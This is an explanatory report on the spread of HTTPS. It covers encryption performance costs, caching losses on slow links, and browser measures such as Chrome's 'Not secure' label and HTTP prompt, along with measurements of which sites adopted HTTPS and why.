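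Suppose a page has 36 small images, each round trip takes 100 ms, and the browser opens six connections under HTTP/1.1. The browser needs six rounds of requests to fetch all the images, which takes 600 ms. HTTP/2 can request all 36 in one round, which saves about 500 ms if the visitor's connection has enough capacity. A TLS 1.2 handshake adds 200 ms, so the encrypted page still finishes about 300 ms sooner than the unencrypted page over HTTP/1.1.

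The security writer Troy Hunt promoted a public demonstration of this effect that loaded 360 images. Critics called the test unrealistic, and he replied that HTTP/2 would still be faster with 36. The gain would be much smaller on a page with two or three images. It comes from HTTP/2, not from encryption, but browsers supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections.

Few sites had this advantage when Naylor and colleagues made their measurements in 2014. HTTP/2 was not yet a standard, and only 5.5% of encrypted connections used its predecessor, Google's SPDY, although 55% of browsers offered it. Their tests on 500 popular sites therefore show how much HTTPS slowed pages down before most of these improvements. On 3G, a quarter of the pages took at least 1.2 seconds longer to load over HTTPS.

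The researchers also recorded about a million encrypted connections in one hour at the European provider. More than half of Twitter's handshakes took over 300 ms, because its servers were in the United States. Google had servers nearby, and its handshakes were the shortest. About 5% of all handshakes took at least ten times as long as a round trip, so something besides distance was also slowing them. Possible causes included busy computers, network congestion and slow checks for revoked certificates.

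KeyCDN's *Analyzing HTTPS Performance Overhead* reports a small test that found almost no difference in speed between HTTP and HTTPS. On a first visit, the first byte arrived 71 ms later over HTTPS, but the page loaded in 1.03 seconds, compared with 1.13 over HTTP. On a repeat visit, HTTPS was 38 ms slower. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and KeyCDN, which runs a content network, has an interest in the result. The test suggests that a well-configured page loads about equally fast either way, but it provides little evidence about slow mobile connections.

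### Shared copies on slow links

Encryption also stops a local network from keeping one shared copy of a page, and none of this fixes that. Suppose 30 pupils at a rural school open the same 2 MB page over a satellite link that carries 2 megabits a second. With plain HTTP, a shared cache at the school can download the page once, in eight seconds, and give everyone a copy. With HTTPS, the cache can't read the page, so the link has to carry it 30 times, which takes four minutes. If the satellite is in a high orbit, each round trip also takes about 600 ms, so a full TLS 1.2 handshake adds 1.2 seconds.

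For most people the loss was smaller. At the mobile carrier that Naylor and colleagues studied, one cache served three million subscribers and saved 2 terabytes of incoming data a day, or about 0.7 MB per subscriber. The cache was already becoming less useful, perhaps because sites were personalising more of their pages. The carrier also compressed pages, which saved the average user only 2.1 MB a day but heavy users more than 300 MB a month.

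Defenders of HTTPS can point to content networks, which store copies of pages with the site owner's permission. These work well for a carrier in a city but don't help the school, because their servers are on the far side of the satellite link. Each pupil's browser can still keep its own copy of a page, but that helps only when the same pupil returns to it.

Singh, Wang and colleagues (2011) proposed HTTPi, a protocol that lets browsers check that nobody has altered a page but leaves the page unencrypted. Any cache could therefore store the page, but someone snooping on a café's network could also read it and learn, for example, which medical condition a visitor had looked up. Browsers never adopted HTTPi.

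Naylor and colleagues expected trusted proxies to become important instead. These are machines that a user or organisation allows to decrypt traffic. The school could install its own CA on the pupils' computers and run a cache that decrypts and stores pages. The school, and anyone who broke into the cache, could then also read the pupils' private messages. The objection still has no good answer for people who share a slow link.

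### When the faster handshake arrived

Dierks and Rescorla (2014) published the first draft of TLS 1.3 in April 2014. The IETF issued the finished standard (Rescorla, 2018) in August 2018 and announced a revised text in July 2026 (*RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, 2026). Faulty equipment already in use limited the design. For example, many servers rejected any connection whose first message contained a version number they didn't recognize. A TLS 1.3 browser therefore puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the usual place and lists the newer version in a separate field that old servers ignore.

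Most of the growth in HTTPS happened before TLS 1.3 was published in August 2018, so TLS 1.3 can't have started it. Large sites had already accepted the slower handshake, and at the European provider, 44% of web connections used HTTPS in September 2014. TLS 1.3 shortened the handshake after most site owners had decided to switch, and it probably made HTTPS easier to accept for sites with distant or mobile visitors.

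The processor load of encryption fell too early to explain when sites switched to HTTPS. Gmail published its figures in 2010, yet browsers still loaded most pages without encryption five years later, and companies still worried about server load in 2016. HTTP/2 fits the timing better, since it arrived in 2015. But it gave a reason to switch only to site owners who knew about it and whose servers supported it, and it didn't help them get a certificate.

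### Larger post-quantum handshakes

The large keys and signatures of post-quantum cryptography could bring back a round trip. On a new TCP connection, a server sends only a few packets before waiting for the browser to confirm they arrived. In 2010 the limit was typically three packets, or about 4,400 bytes. In ImperialViolet's example, Bank of America's four certificates came to 4,914 bytes, so visitors had to wait for another round trip.

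Many servers now send about ten packets, or roughly 14,600 bytes, before waiting for a reply. Let's Encrypt calculated that a conventional post-quantum certificate chain would take 7,260 bytes, about half of that. A longer chain or a server with old settings could exceed the limit. Visitors would then lose the 100 ms that TLS 1.3 had saved them. Merkle Tree Certificates would avoid this, because their 736 bytes fit in a single packet.

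## How browsers put pressure on unencrypted sites

Cheap certificates and faster handshakes removed most of the reasons to avoid HTTPS, but site owners who were content with HTTP still had no reason to switch. Browser makers could give them one, because they decide which features a site can use and what appears beside its name in the address bar. Google also decides how high the site ranks in its search results. Google began to use this influence in 2014, and Mozilla announced its own plan in 2015. The first measures penalized unencrypted sites only slightly, but by October 2026 Chrome was interrupting visitors before it opened such a site.

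### A small advantage in search

In August 2014 Google began ranking HTTPS pages slightly higher in its search results. According to Google's *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014), the change affected fewer than 1% of searches, and HTTPS counted for less than the quality of a page's content. If two florists had equally good pages, the one using HTTPS might rank higher. Google said it might give HTTPS more weight later, after site owners had had time to switch.

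Some commenters on Google's 2014 post objected even to this, because site owners would have to buy a certificate and a dedicated internet address. One asked Google to wait until certificates were much cheaper, and another wished that Google would give them away. Let's Encrypt did not open for another 16 months.

The ranking advantage was probably too small to persuade many site owners. According to Cloudflare's *HTTPS or bust*, a history of these measures from early 2018, Firefox opened 31.7% of pages over HTTPS when Google announced the change and 35.4% almost nine months later.

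### Features for encrypted pages only

A web page can read a phone's location or use its camera if the visitor gives permission. Suppose the hospital's website requests a visitor's location over plain HTTP to show the nearest clinic, and the visitor agrees. Anyone who controls part of the route between the phone and the website, such as the café's router, can add a script to the page. The browser can't distinguish that script from the hospital's own, so the visitor's permission lets the added script read the location too.

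Browser makers began to limit some browser features to secure contexts, which are pages that arrive over HTTPS or come from the user's own computer. In February 2015 Joel Weinberger of Google proposed this limit for location, cameras and microphones, motion sensors, full-screen display and copy-protected video. A site with a store finder that used the visitor's location would need HTTPS to keep it working properly.

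On 30 April 2015, Mozilla announced a broader plan in *Deprecating Non-Secure HTTP*. Mozilla would set a date after which all new browser features would work only on secure sites. It would also gradually withdraw existing features from HTTP sites, after weighing the security benefit against the number of sites that would break. In a draft quoted by Fortune (2015), Richard Barnes and Martin Thomson of Mozilla said they wanted to make it "less appealing to deploy new things over HTTP".

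Mozilla still had to decide which features counted as new. One suggestion was to restrict only features that a page couldn't imitate with its own scripts. HTTP pages could then use new visual effects but couldn't access new kinds of hardware.

*Deprecating HTTP*, written by an Akamai employee, objected to withholding features unrelated to security. Chrome restricted only sensitive features. Barnes, answering a similar question under Mozilla's announcement, said that few features are free of risk. For example, nobody had thought that letting pages draw pictures threatened privacy until researchers showed that sites could recognise a visitor's device from small differences in the drawings. But HTTPS sites can do this too, so the risk is a poor reason to withhold a feature only from HTTP sites. The better argument for Mozilla's plan was that it gave sites an incentive to switch to HTTPS.

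Mozilla did not put the first part fully into effect until January 2018, when Anne van Kesteren announced that all new features visible to websites would require a secure context. Like HTTP/2, the rule affected people who were building something new, and an old site that used no new features could ignore it.

### The "Not secure" label

In 2014, browsers warned visitors about an expired certificate but not about a site with no encryption at all. That December, Palmer proposed on behalf of Chrome's security team that browsers mark HTTP pages as non-secure (*Proposal*, 2014). He said Chrome would begin the transition in 2015. Monica Chew of Mozilla replied that efforts to make HTTPS cheap and easy also had to advance.

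Chrome's first label appeared in January 2017, 13 months after Let's Encrypt opened. Chromium's *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure* lists the stages:

| Date | Chrome version | Where "Not secure" appeared |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 56 | HTTP pages with a password or credit card field |
| October 2017 | 62 | Also on any HTTP page where the visitor typed something, and on every HTTP page in Incognito mode |
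| July 2018 | 68 | Every HTTP page |
| October 2018 | 70 | The label turned red when the visitor typed something |

In January 2017 the owner of a shop or forum could avoid Chrome's "Not secure" label by encrypting only the login and payment pages. From October, a search box or comment form on an unencrypted page could also trigger it. In July 2018 Chrome extended the label to unencrypted pages with nothing to fill in, such as a photo gallery or a blog. Labeled pages still worked as before. On phones there was no room for the words, so Chrome showed only an icon.

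Schechter (2017) reported in *Next Steps Toward More Connection Security* that the fraction of desktop page visits that went to HTTP pages with password or card forms fell by 23% in the three months after the label appeared.

Some of this fall would have happened anyway, because the whole web was moving to HTTPS. Cloudflare's figures allow a rough comparison. Firefox opened 51.9% of pages over HTTPS when the label appeared and 56.3% when Schechter published her result, so the unencrypted share fell from 48.1% to 43.7%:

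`(48.1 − 43.7) / 48.1 = 9%`

Unencrypted login and payment pages were therefore disappearing more than twice as fast as unencrypted pages in general. But the two figures come from different browsers, and Mozilla was then also adding a login-form warning that Cloudflare considered more prominent than Chrome's. Site owners may have been encrypting their login pages first even without pressure. On the other hand, Google had announced the label in September 2016, and the 23% excludes owners who acted before it appeared. The label very probably helped, but this figure doesn't measure how much.

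### Who reacted to it

Visitors probably played a small part. In *Moving Towards a More Secure Web*, Schechter (2016) summarised studies which found that people don't treat a missing "secure" icon as a warning and stop noticing warnings that appear too often. Chromium cites *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* for the first finding. An explicit "Not secure" label should work better than a missing icon, but DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that people can overlook the label too.

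Even visitors who notice the label can only leave or carry on, because they can't encrypt the site themselves. The owner can remove the label by installing a certificate, and has reason to, since they see it whenever they visit their own site and have to imagine customers seeing it too. A few worried customers may be enough to make the owner call the hosting company. Google intended this pressure. When it extended the label to all HTTP pages, it wrote in *A milestone for Chrome security* that the warning "motivates the site's owner". It also told owners to look out for messages in Search Console, the service where they check how their site appears in Google's results.

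The dates also suggest that owners were responding to the announcements. Of the 100 top sites that Google tracked, 37 used HTTPS by default in September 2016, when Google announced its plan. By February 2018 the number was 81, according to Google's *A secure web is here to stay* (2018), although Chrome didn't label every HTTP page until that July. Large companies had other reasons to switch, and the staff to do it, so the label can explain only part of the change.

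### Why the pressure rose slowly

The Chrome team's original proposal included a possible timetable based on how much of people's browsing was already secure. Browsers would mark HTTP pages as dubious once the secure share passed 65% and as non-secure once it passed 75%. At 85% they would stop marking secure pages, because security would be normal. The team offered these numbers only as a starting point for discussion, but Google did raise the pressure roughly in step with adoption, as Cloudflare's figures show:

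| Date | Measure | Pages opened over HTTPS in Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Small advantage in Google search | 31.7% |
| April 2015 | Mozilla's plan to withhold features | 35.4% |
| January 2017 | Label on password and card forms | 51.9% |
| October 2017 | Label on more HTTP pages | 62.5% about a month earlier |
| January 2018 | Mozilla limits all new features to secure pages | 69.9% |
| July 2018 | Label on every HTTP page | About 75% (forecast from February) |

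Warnings become less effective if they appear constantly. If Chrome had shown a prompt before every HTTP page in April 2015, people would have had to dismiss one for almost two thirds of the pages they opened, and they would soon have clicked without reading. Permission prompts for AI agents carry the same risk.

A browser that made most of the web awkward to use could also lose users to its competitors. A commenter told Mozilla that a similar tactic might work for a browser with 80% of the market but would only drive people away from Firefox.

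Site owners also needed a practical way to comply. In 2014 they could fairly respond to a warning by complaining about prices. By 2018 Chromium could point them to free certificates and to many hosting companies that let them turn on HTTPS by ticking a box. As HTTPS spread, each new warning would also appear less often, which made it easier for browser makers to introduce.

### The end of the padlock

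Browsers began showing a padlock for encrypted sites in the 1990s, according to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*. Many people took it as a sign that a site was honest, so Google redesigned the icon in 2016. In a study Google ran in 2021, still only 11% of participants understood precisely what the padlock meant. Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023) quotes Google as saying that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS and so displayed the padlock. The FBI had published a warning not to rely on it.

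Chrome dropped the word "Secure" from the address bar in September 2018. Cloudflare expected the padlock to follow in January 2019, but Google didn't begin replacing it until September 2023. On desktop computers, the replacement is a "tune" icon that opens a site's settings. Helme's *It's been a really long time coming* lists Google's reasons, including that the new icon doesn't suggest a site is trustworthy and looks more like something to click. On iPhones, Google planned to remove the padlock without replacing it.

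In 2014, browsers gave encrypted sites a mark of approval and left unencrypted sites unmarked. They have since dropped that mark and now warn users about sites without HTTPS.

### Automatic upgrades

Many sites supported HTTPS by 2023, but old links and bookmarks still led to their HTTP addresses. In May, Thompson (2023) announced in *Intent to Ship* that Chrome would try HTTPS first for every page. If someone clicks a link to http://example.com, Chrome requests https://example.com instead and quickly falls back to HTTP if the server can't provide it. Google started with a limited group in July and extended the feature to all users of Chrome's stable version on 16 October, according to Vumetric's *Google Chrome now auto-upgrades to secure connections for all users* (2023).

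Site owners didn't have to do anything. Chrome tried HTTPS on each site, whereas the older HTTPS Everywhere extension had needed volunteers to write rules for individual sites.

The upgrade protects a visitor from someone who only eavesdrops on the connection, but not from someone who controls the café's router and can block the HTTPS request until Chrome falls back to HTTP. A site's owner can prevent this for returning visitors with HSTS, an instruction to browsers to use only HTTPS for the site in future. But many owners don't set it, and some sites don't support HTTPS at all.

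In its August 2023 announcement, reposted as *Google Chrome moving towards HTTPS by default*, Google said that a "stubborn 5-10%" of traffic still used HTTP. It wanted Chrome to ask permission before using HTTP at all, but thought the web was not quite ready for that.

### A prompt before the connection

Chrome had offered such a prompt since 2022 to people who turned on a setting called "Always Use Secure Connections". In October 2025, Thompson, Acer and colleagues announced in *HTTPS by default* that Google would turn the setting on for everyone a year later. They gave two main reasons. First, growth in HTTPS had largely stopped around 2020, so the remaining risk would not go away by itself. Second, an attacker needs only one unencrypted page to send someone to a malicious site, even if all their other connections are secure. Software for such attacks is easy to obtain, and attackers had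 already used HTTP to break into the devices of specific victims.

The "Not secure" label could not stop an attacker from reading or changing data, because it appears only after Chrome has made the connection, when the attacker may already have done so. It also never appears on a redirect, which is a reply that sends the browser to another address. Many of the remaining HTTP connections were redirects to HTTPS sites, so visitors saw a secure page at the end and didn't know that an earlier connection had been unencrypted.

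Google introduced the prompt in stages:

1. It tried the new default on a small percentage of users in Chrome 141.
2. It planned to turn the prompt on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's Enhanced Safe Browsing.
3. Chrome 154 reached the stable channel on 22 September 2026 with the prompt on by default, as 窓の杜's *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026) reports.
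4. On 21 October, Google announced that the default now applied to all users.

When someone visits a site without HTTPS, Chrome first tries an encrypted connection. If that fails, it shows a page warning that an attacker could see or change what passes between the visitor and the site, with buttons to go back or continue. If the visitor continues, Chrome shows the page again only after they have stayed away from the site for at least two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*. A weekly visitor therefore sees the warning once, but a monthly visitor sees it on every visit.

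Thompson and colleagues put unencrypted pages at about one in 50, so a person who opens 500 pages a week would see ten prompts if Chrome asked before every unencrypted page. Most of those prompts disappear if Chrome asks only about sites that the person has never visited or hasn't visited in a long time, because people tend to return to the same few sites. In the Chrome 141 trial, the median user saw fewer than one prompt a week, and a user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three.

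The numbers were lower still in 2026, when nearly 95% of desktop users saw no prompt in a given week and under 1% saw three or more. Phone users saw even fewer prompts. Before the change, Google had contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP connections, which may have helped. Many of them had never given the switch any attention, though it was not especially hard.

People are more likely to read a prompt carefully if they rarely see one, but these figures measure only how often prompts appear, not how many people turn back. Someone who wants to read about local history and knows of no other site will probably continue. The prompt is more useful if an attacker blocks the HTTPS version of a bank's website. A customer who has never seen the prompt there has good reason to be suspicious and hasn't yet sent a password.

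### Addresses that no CA can validate

The new default doesn't cover private addresses. These include local numerical addresses, such as 192.168.0.1, which many people type to reach their home router, and single-word names, such as intranet/, which work only inside an organisation's network.

A CA can't issue a publicly trusted certificate for 192.168.0.1 because nobody owns that address. Millions of routers can use it at once, each on its own network. If a CA gave one person a certificate for it, that person could impersonate everyone else's router. ACME's challenges wouldn't help, since the CA's request has to reach one particular machine to prove that the applicant controls it.

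Private addresses make up the largest part of the HTTP that remains. Thompson and colleagues calculated the HTTPS share with and without them:

| System | All sites | Public sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 84% | Nearly 97% |
| Windows | 95% | 98% |

On Android and Mac, the HTTPS share for public sites is over 99%. The share on Linux is probably so different because many Linux users are developers or administrators, who often open pages on their own networks. If Chrome had asked about those pages, these users would have seen far more prompts and could have done little about most of them.

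Google also considers private sites less dangerous because an attacker has to be on the same local network to interfere. This reasoning usually holds for a home router, but it is weaker for an office, where an infected computer or a dishonest colleague may already be on the network. Users can turn on prompts for private sites in Chrome's settings.

An internal site with an ordinary domain name doesn't get the exemption. ITmedia's *Chromeで「HTTPサイトにつなぐと警告」が標準に* warns administrators that Chrome may show the prompt for such a site even if only employees can reach it. The domain's owner can still get a certificate for the site through the DNS challenge, which works even if the CA can't reach the machine. AVM's routers avoid the problem in a similar way, since each has a unique name.

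Some public sites also stayed on HTTP because they communicate with devices at private addresses. For example, a manufacturer may run a page at config.example.com that sends settings to a customer's router at 192.168.0.1. The router accepts only HTTP, and browsers would block messages to it from an HTTPS page as mixed content, so the manufacturer had to leave the page unencrypted. Chrome now allows these messages if the customer grants the page permission to access the local network, so the manufacturer can encrypt the page.

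### Old sites and hobby sites

Mozilla's 2015 announcement drew 288 comments, many of the early ones from people who ran small sites for pleasure. One remembered that half the students in his dormitory had run their own web servers. Another had a photo gallery and a blog, and paid $10 a year for each domain and another $10 for hosting. Adding GoDaddy's $69 certificate would have more than quadrupled the cost of one such site. Others worried about old reference pages that nobody maintained. Mill, in *We're Deprecating HTTP And It's Going To Be Okay*, considers the most sincere of these laments to be an essay by Ben Klemens, who called Mozilla's requirement "the real end of the DIY era".

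Barnes replied that nobody had to switch. HTTPS would get "more awesome" over time and HTTP "less awesome", and site owners who were satisfied with that could stay on HTTP. Another commenter asked why Mozilla had to make HTTP worse instead of leaving it alone. The question was fair, because under the second part of Mozilla's plan, sites that had done nothing wrong would lose features they already used.

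In 2014, John Mueller of Google told owners who said their sites contained nothing secret that HTTPS also protects the integrity of their pages, Search Engine Watch reported. Without HTTPS, someone who controls a café's router can insert malicious code into a photo gallery as easily as into a bank's website. A gallery owner who stays on HTTP therefore puts visitors at risk.

Site owners' complaint about the price of certificates was reasonable in April 2015. Commenters pointed to StartCom's free certificates and to Let's Encrypt, but Let's Encrypt had not opened yet. Some owners also believed that each encrypted site needed its own internet address. Others corrected them, explaining that almost all browsers could by then specify the site during the handshake, so a server could hold many certificates at one address. The main exceptions were old Android phones and Internet Explorer on Windows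 XP.

By 2026 the complaint was much weaker for sites with an active owner, because certificates are free and many hosting companies install them automatically. The complaint still applies to a site whose author has died or lost interest. Such a site may hold the only good account of some obscure subject, and nobody is left to encrypt it. Chrome warns new readers about attackers before letting them continue to the site, and some will turn back.

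Who should make these decisions is still an open question. Google asked for comments on four mailing lists before it introduced its label for unencrypted sites, and Mozilla held a public discussion of its own plan, but website owners had no vote. In early 2018 Chrome already accounted for 56.6% of the desktop requests that Cloudflare handled, which made the label hard for most owners to ignore. Cloudflare suggested that Google also had a commercial motive, since people who feel safe online spend more time with the advertisements Google sells. Cloudflare had an interest too, because it was offering worried owners an easy way to remove the label.

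Browser makers can reasonably say that somebody has to protect visitors, who can't inspect a connection for themselves. They also moved slowly. Google announced the label 22 months before it appeared on every HTTP page, and gave site owners a year's notice of the prompt. But nothing obliges Google to give that much notice, and it gave only about three months for its ban on P-256 CA keys.

Users can turn off the HTTP prompt in Chrome's settings, and organisations can turn it off in the browsers they manage for employees, but website owners can't turn it off for their visitors.

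## Which changes moved which sites

Free certificates, automatic set-up by hosting companies, faster protocols and browser warnings all arrived within a few years of one another, while the share of encrypted pages was rising anyway, so timing alone doesn't show which mattered most. Comparing large sites with small ones helps, because the changes didn't reach them equally.

### The climb and the plateau

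Google's *Transparency Report* has tracked HTTPS use in Chrome since early 2015, using data from people who agree to share usage statistics. Thompson and colleagues put the share of pages opened over HTTPS at 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, with little growth since. The second range is somewhat high, because their graph doesn't show every operating system except Linux above 90% until 2022.

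HTTPS use grew especially fast midway through its rise. Between autumn 2016 and autumn 2017, the share of Chrome traffic using HTTPS rose from 42% to 64% on Android and from 60% to over 75% on Macs, according to Google's *Say “yes” to HTTPS*.

*The State of https Adoption on the Web*, by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, gives Mozilla's most detailed figures. They cover page loads by more than 140 million Firefox users in January 2025. The last column leaves out local addresses, such as those of home routers.

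| System | HTTPS | HTTP, local address | HTTP, public site | HTTPS share of public sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | 91.3% | 6.0% | 2.7% | 97.1% |
| macOS | 96.6% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| Linux | 86.4% | 10.5% | 3.1% | 96.5% |
| Android | 93.8% | 0.8% | 5.4% | 94.6% |

Kerschbaumer and colleagues suggest that HTTPS growth slowed because more people in poorer countries came online. Regional figures give this some support, since Firefox used HTTPS for 96.8% of page loads in North America but only 80.5% in Africa. But local addresses accounted for 5.5% of all page loads and unencrypted public sites for only 2.4%, so free certificates and browser warnings could hardly affect most of the remaining HTTP traffic.

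### Counting pages and counting sites

Suppose the web consists of one search engine and 99 hobby sites, and the search engine gets 60% of page loads. If only the search engine adopts HTTPS, 60% of page loads use it but only 1% of sites do. If only the hobby sites adopt it, those shares are 40% and 99%. The page-load share is a better guide to how exposed visitors are, and the site share is a better guide to how many owners have adopted HTTPS.

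Felt, Barnes and colleagues, in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, compared the two measures in February 2017. More than half of desktop browsing already used HTTPS, but support fell steadily as sites became less popular:

| Group scanned | Supported HTTPS |
|---|---|
| 100 most popular sites | 87% |
| 1,000 most popular | 70% |
| 10,000 most popular | 60% |
| 100,000 most popular | 51% |
| 1 million most popular | 40% |
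| All servers found on the public IPv4 internet | 10% |

Even these percentages overstate how well the sites protected visitors. Only 10% of the top million redirected visitors from HTTP to HTTPS, so on many sites that supported encryption, people who followed an old link still got the unencrypted page. The last row includes abandoned machines and home devices that few people would call websites.

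The encrypted share of page loads also depends on browsing habits. Someone who opens nine unencrypted sites in separate tabs from an encrypted search results page loads one encrypted page in ten. If they instead return to the results page between visits, half of their page loads are encrypted.

Felt and colleagues think HTTPS was less common in Chrome on Android than on desktop mainly because people used apps for search and social media, which left the browser with a larger proportion of small sites. If so, the HTTPS share of page loads on Android is a better indicator of adoption by small sites than the desktop share. The Android share rose 22 percentage points in the year to autumn 2017, which suggests that smaller sites were switching quickly by then.

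### Large sites moved the page-load figure

A few heavily used sites can greatly raise the HTTPS share of page loads. Facebook, for example, often changes the address in the browser without loading a new page. When Felt and colleagues counted such changes as page loads, that share was 20 percentage points higher in desktop Chrome.

Let's Encrypt's own certificates had little to do with this. By 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued most of the web's valid certificates, but its certificates secured under 4% of full handshakes in Firefox's test version, up from 0.44% in March 2017. Aas and colleagues found that it supplied certificates to 35% of the HTTPS sites in the top million, but only 5% of those in the top thousand. None of the top hundred used Let's Encrypt until Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, switched to it in July 2019.

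A single page load can involve many handshakes. The Washington Post's home page made 262 requests to 41 different addresses when Felt and colleagues examined it, and a browser may need a separate handshake for each address. Big advertising and content networks therefore weigh heavily in the Firefox figure, and Let's Encrypt's share of pages may have been higher. But that share would have to be many times higher to account for most of the growth in page loads.

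Large companies could already afford certificates in 2010, so they must have had other reasons to switch. Felt and colleagues credit public demand and the wish to use browser features that required HTTPS, though they didn't test either explanation. Several events outside the certificate business may also have contributed.

**Tools for stealing logins.** In October 2010 a programmer released Firesheep, a free Firefox extension that let anyone on an open Wi-Fi network take over other people's logged-in accounts. It made an old weakness obvious to people who knew nothing about networks. Firesheep may have helped push Twitter to turn on HTTPS by default in February 2012, but it can't explain every early switch, because Gmail had switched nine months before Firesheep appeared.

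**The surveillance disclosures.** In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, about the mass collection of internet traffic. Felt and colleagues write that many large sites adopted HTTPS after surveillance and tampering became publicly known. But of their three examples, Gmail and Twitter switched before 2013, and the New York Times didn't switch until January 2017. The disclosures also can't have inspired Let's Encrypt, because its founders had set up their nonprofit a month earlier. The disclosures probably made it easier to find sponsors and to persuade engineers that ordinary pages needed encryption, but a count of websites doesn't measure either effect.

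**Government orders.** The 2015 US order applied only to federal websites, which are a tiny part of the web. It may have set an example for other sites, but it couldn't directly affect them.

Changes by country also suggest that some causes worked across borders. The table compares HTTPS use in Firefox in February 2017 (Felt and colleagues) and January 2025 (Kerschbaumer and colleagues). The earlier figures are for the median user and the later ones are for all page loads, so small differences mean little.

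| Country | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 67% | 96.4% |
| Germany | 64% | 95.9% |
| India | 65% | 83.2% |
| Indonesia | 59% | 71.5% |
| Japan | 37% | 93.8% |
| South Korea | 33% | 91.2% |

Japan and South Korea started far behind but nearly caught up. In 2017, 75% of the hundred most popular sites in South Korea supported HTTPS, about as many as in Spain or Canada, yet South Koreans opened far fewer encrypted pages. Felt and colleagues suggest that people spend most of their time on the first few sites in a top-hundred list. The later rise may therefore have depended on a few large local sites.

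### What happened to 141,000 popular sites

Aas and colleagues tracked about 141,000 domains that remained among the million most popular on five dates between summer 2015 and January 2019. Because the list stays the same, new sites can't distort the comparison. The table shows how many of the domains had no TLS and how many used certificates from the main CAs. Symantec, GeoTrust and Thawte share a column because their numbers collapsed at the same time.

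| Date | No TLS | Let's Encrypt | Comodo | DigiCert | Symantec, GeoTrust and Thawte |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | 62,142 | None | 17,624 | 4,669 | 20,698 |
| January 2016 | 56,280 | 330 | 23,905 | 4,718 | 22,370 |
| February 2017 | 48,511 | 8,199 | 26,411 | 4,694 | 20,357 |
| January 2018 | 30,115 | 18,326 | 32,404 | 7,419 | 17,215 |
| January 2019 | 20,362 | 30,229 | 32,059 | 20,811 | 561 |

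The number without TLS fell by 41,780, from 44% of the domains to 14%. Let's Encrypt gained 30,229 domains over the same period, and it would be easy to conclude that it had encrypted nearly three quarters of the newcomers. But 75% of the long-popular sites that used Let's Encrypt had previously had a certificate from another CA, most often Comodo or GeoTrust. Applying that percentage to the table gives a very different estimate:

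`25% × 30,229 = about 7,600 sites new to HTTPS`

`7,600 / 41,780 = 18%`

This is rough, partly because Aas and colleagues calculated the 75% from a set of 94,000 sites that doesn't match the table. Even so, most of these popular sites probably got their first certificate from somewhere other than Let's Encrypt. Many of the others would have had HTTPS without it, though it saved them money and work. Across the whole web, by contrast, most sites that adopted Let's Encrypt had never used HTTPS before.

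Comodo gained 6,281 domains between summer 2015 and January 2016, when Let's Encrypt had only just opened. Cloudflare may explain part of this growth, since its free certificates rarely came from Let's Encrypt. Aas and colleagues list Cloudflare as the issuer for 7.4 million names in early 2019, just over half of the encrypted names on its servers, so other CAs must have supplied certificates for many of the rest. If Comodo was the main supplier, much of its growth came from certificates that site owners never paid for. This is a guess, because the counts don't show who ordered Comodo's certificates.

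DigiCert's rise is less likely to reflect new demand for HTTPS. In 2018 it gained 13,392 domains, while the three brands in the last column lost 16,654. This would fit existing Symantec customers moving to DigiCert certificates after DigiCert bought Symantec's certificate business. Domains that changed brands already used HTTPS, so most of DigiCert's growth probably didn't add to its spread.

The number of domains without TLS fell by only 14% between January 2016 and February 2017, Let's Encrypt's first full year, then by 38% in the next 11 months and 32% in the year after that. Free certificates were available throughout, so their availability alone can't explain the acceleration. Browser pressure is a plausible cause, since Chrome's first "Not secure" labels appeared in January 2017. However, hosting companies were also adding automatic certificates during those years, and the five dates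 are too far apart to separate the two effects.

### Small sites followed their hosts

Mirian, Thompson and colleagues (2018), in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, looked for traits shared by small sites that supported HTTPS. In August 2017 they scanned the million most popular sites and found that 60% of the top 10,000 supported HTTPS, compared with 45% of the rest. They also checked whether HTTPS support was related to the price of certificates or to a site's age, server software or hosting company.

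A site's age was a poor predictor of whether it used HTTPS, and many recently opened sites used plain HTTP. The type of server software was an equally poor predictor. Among the smaller sites, the mutual information between support for Certbot and use of HTTPS was 0.003, on a scale the researchers describe as 0 when two facts are unrelated and 1 when one completely determines the other. Certbot worked on more than half of the servers, but owners still had to run it.

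The hosting company made a much larger difference. Mirian and colleagues opened accounts with eight providers and built sites there to see how customers got HTTPS. The table combines their experience with the scan of smaller sites.

| Where the site was hosted | How customers got HTTPS | Smaller sites with HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Free and automatic | 80.6% |
| Google | Free, automatic on some services | 59.2% |
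| OVH | Free, automatic for new sites | 49.2% |
| GoDaddy | Usually for a fee | 23.8% |
| The organisation's own servers | The organisation arranged it | 25.4% |

Part of the gap could come from differences between the companies' customers. Someone who signs up with Cloudflare may already care about security, while someone who picks GoDaddy may mainly want an easy way to register a name. But this probably doesn't explain all 57 percentage points, because Cloudflare's customers got encryption without having to ask.

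OVH also provided free, automatic certificates, but only about half of its smaller sites had HTTPS. A default that applies only to new customers doesn't change older sites, so its full effect can take years to appear. The scan took place a few months before the researchers tried the services, and some companies may have changed their offers in between.

Price mattered separately from automatic set-up. Among smaller sites that changed CA, 29% moved to Let's Encrypt, compared with 7.7% among the top 10,000. A site that changes CA already has someone who knows how to install a certificate, so price was probably a major reason to move. Lower prices also helped owners who had never used HTTPS, but these figures don't measure that.

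None of this evidence isolates the effect of Let's Encrypt. In *How to bring HTTPS to the masses?*, Aertsen (2016) set out to measure the certificates Let's Encrypt issued in its first year, but a count of certificates can't show how many of those sites would have stayed on HTTP without it. A better test would compare similar hosting companies that turned on free certificates at different times, and check whether sites hosted by the earlier companies switched to HTTPS sooner.

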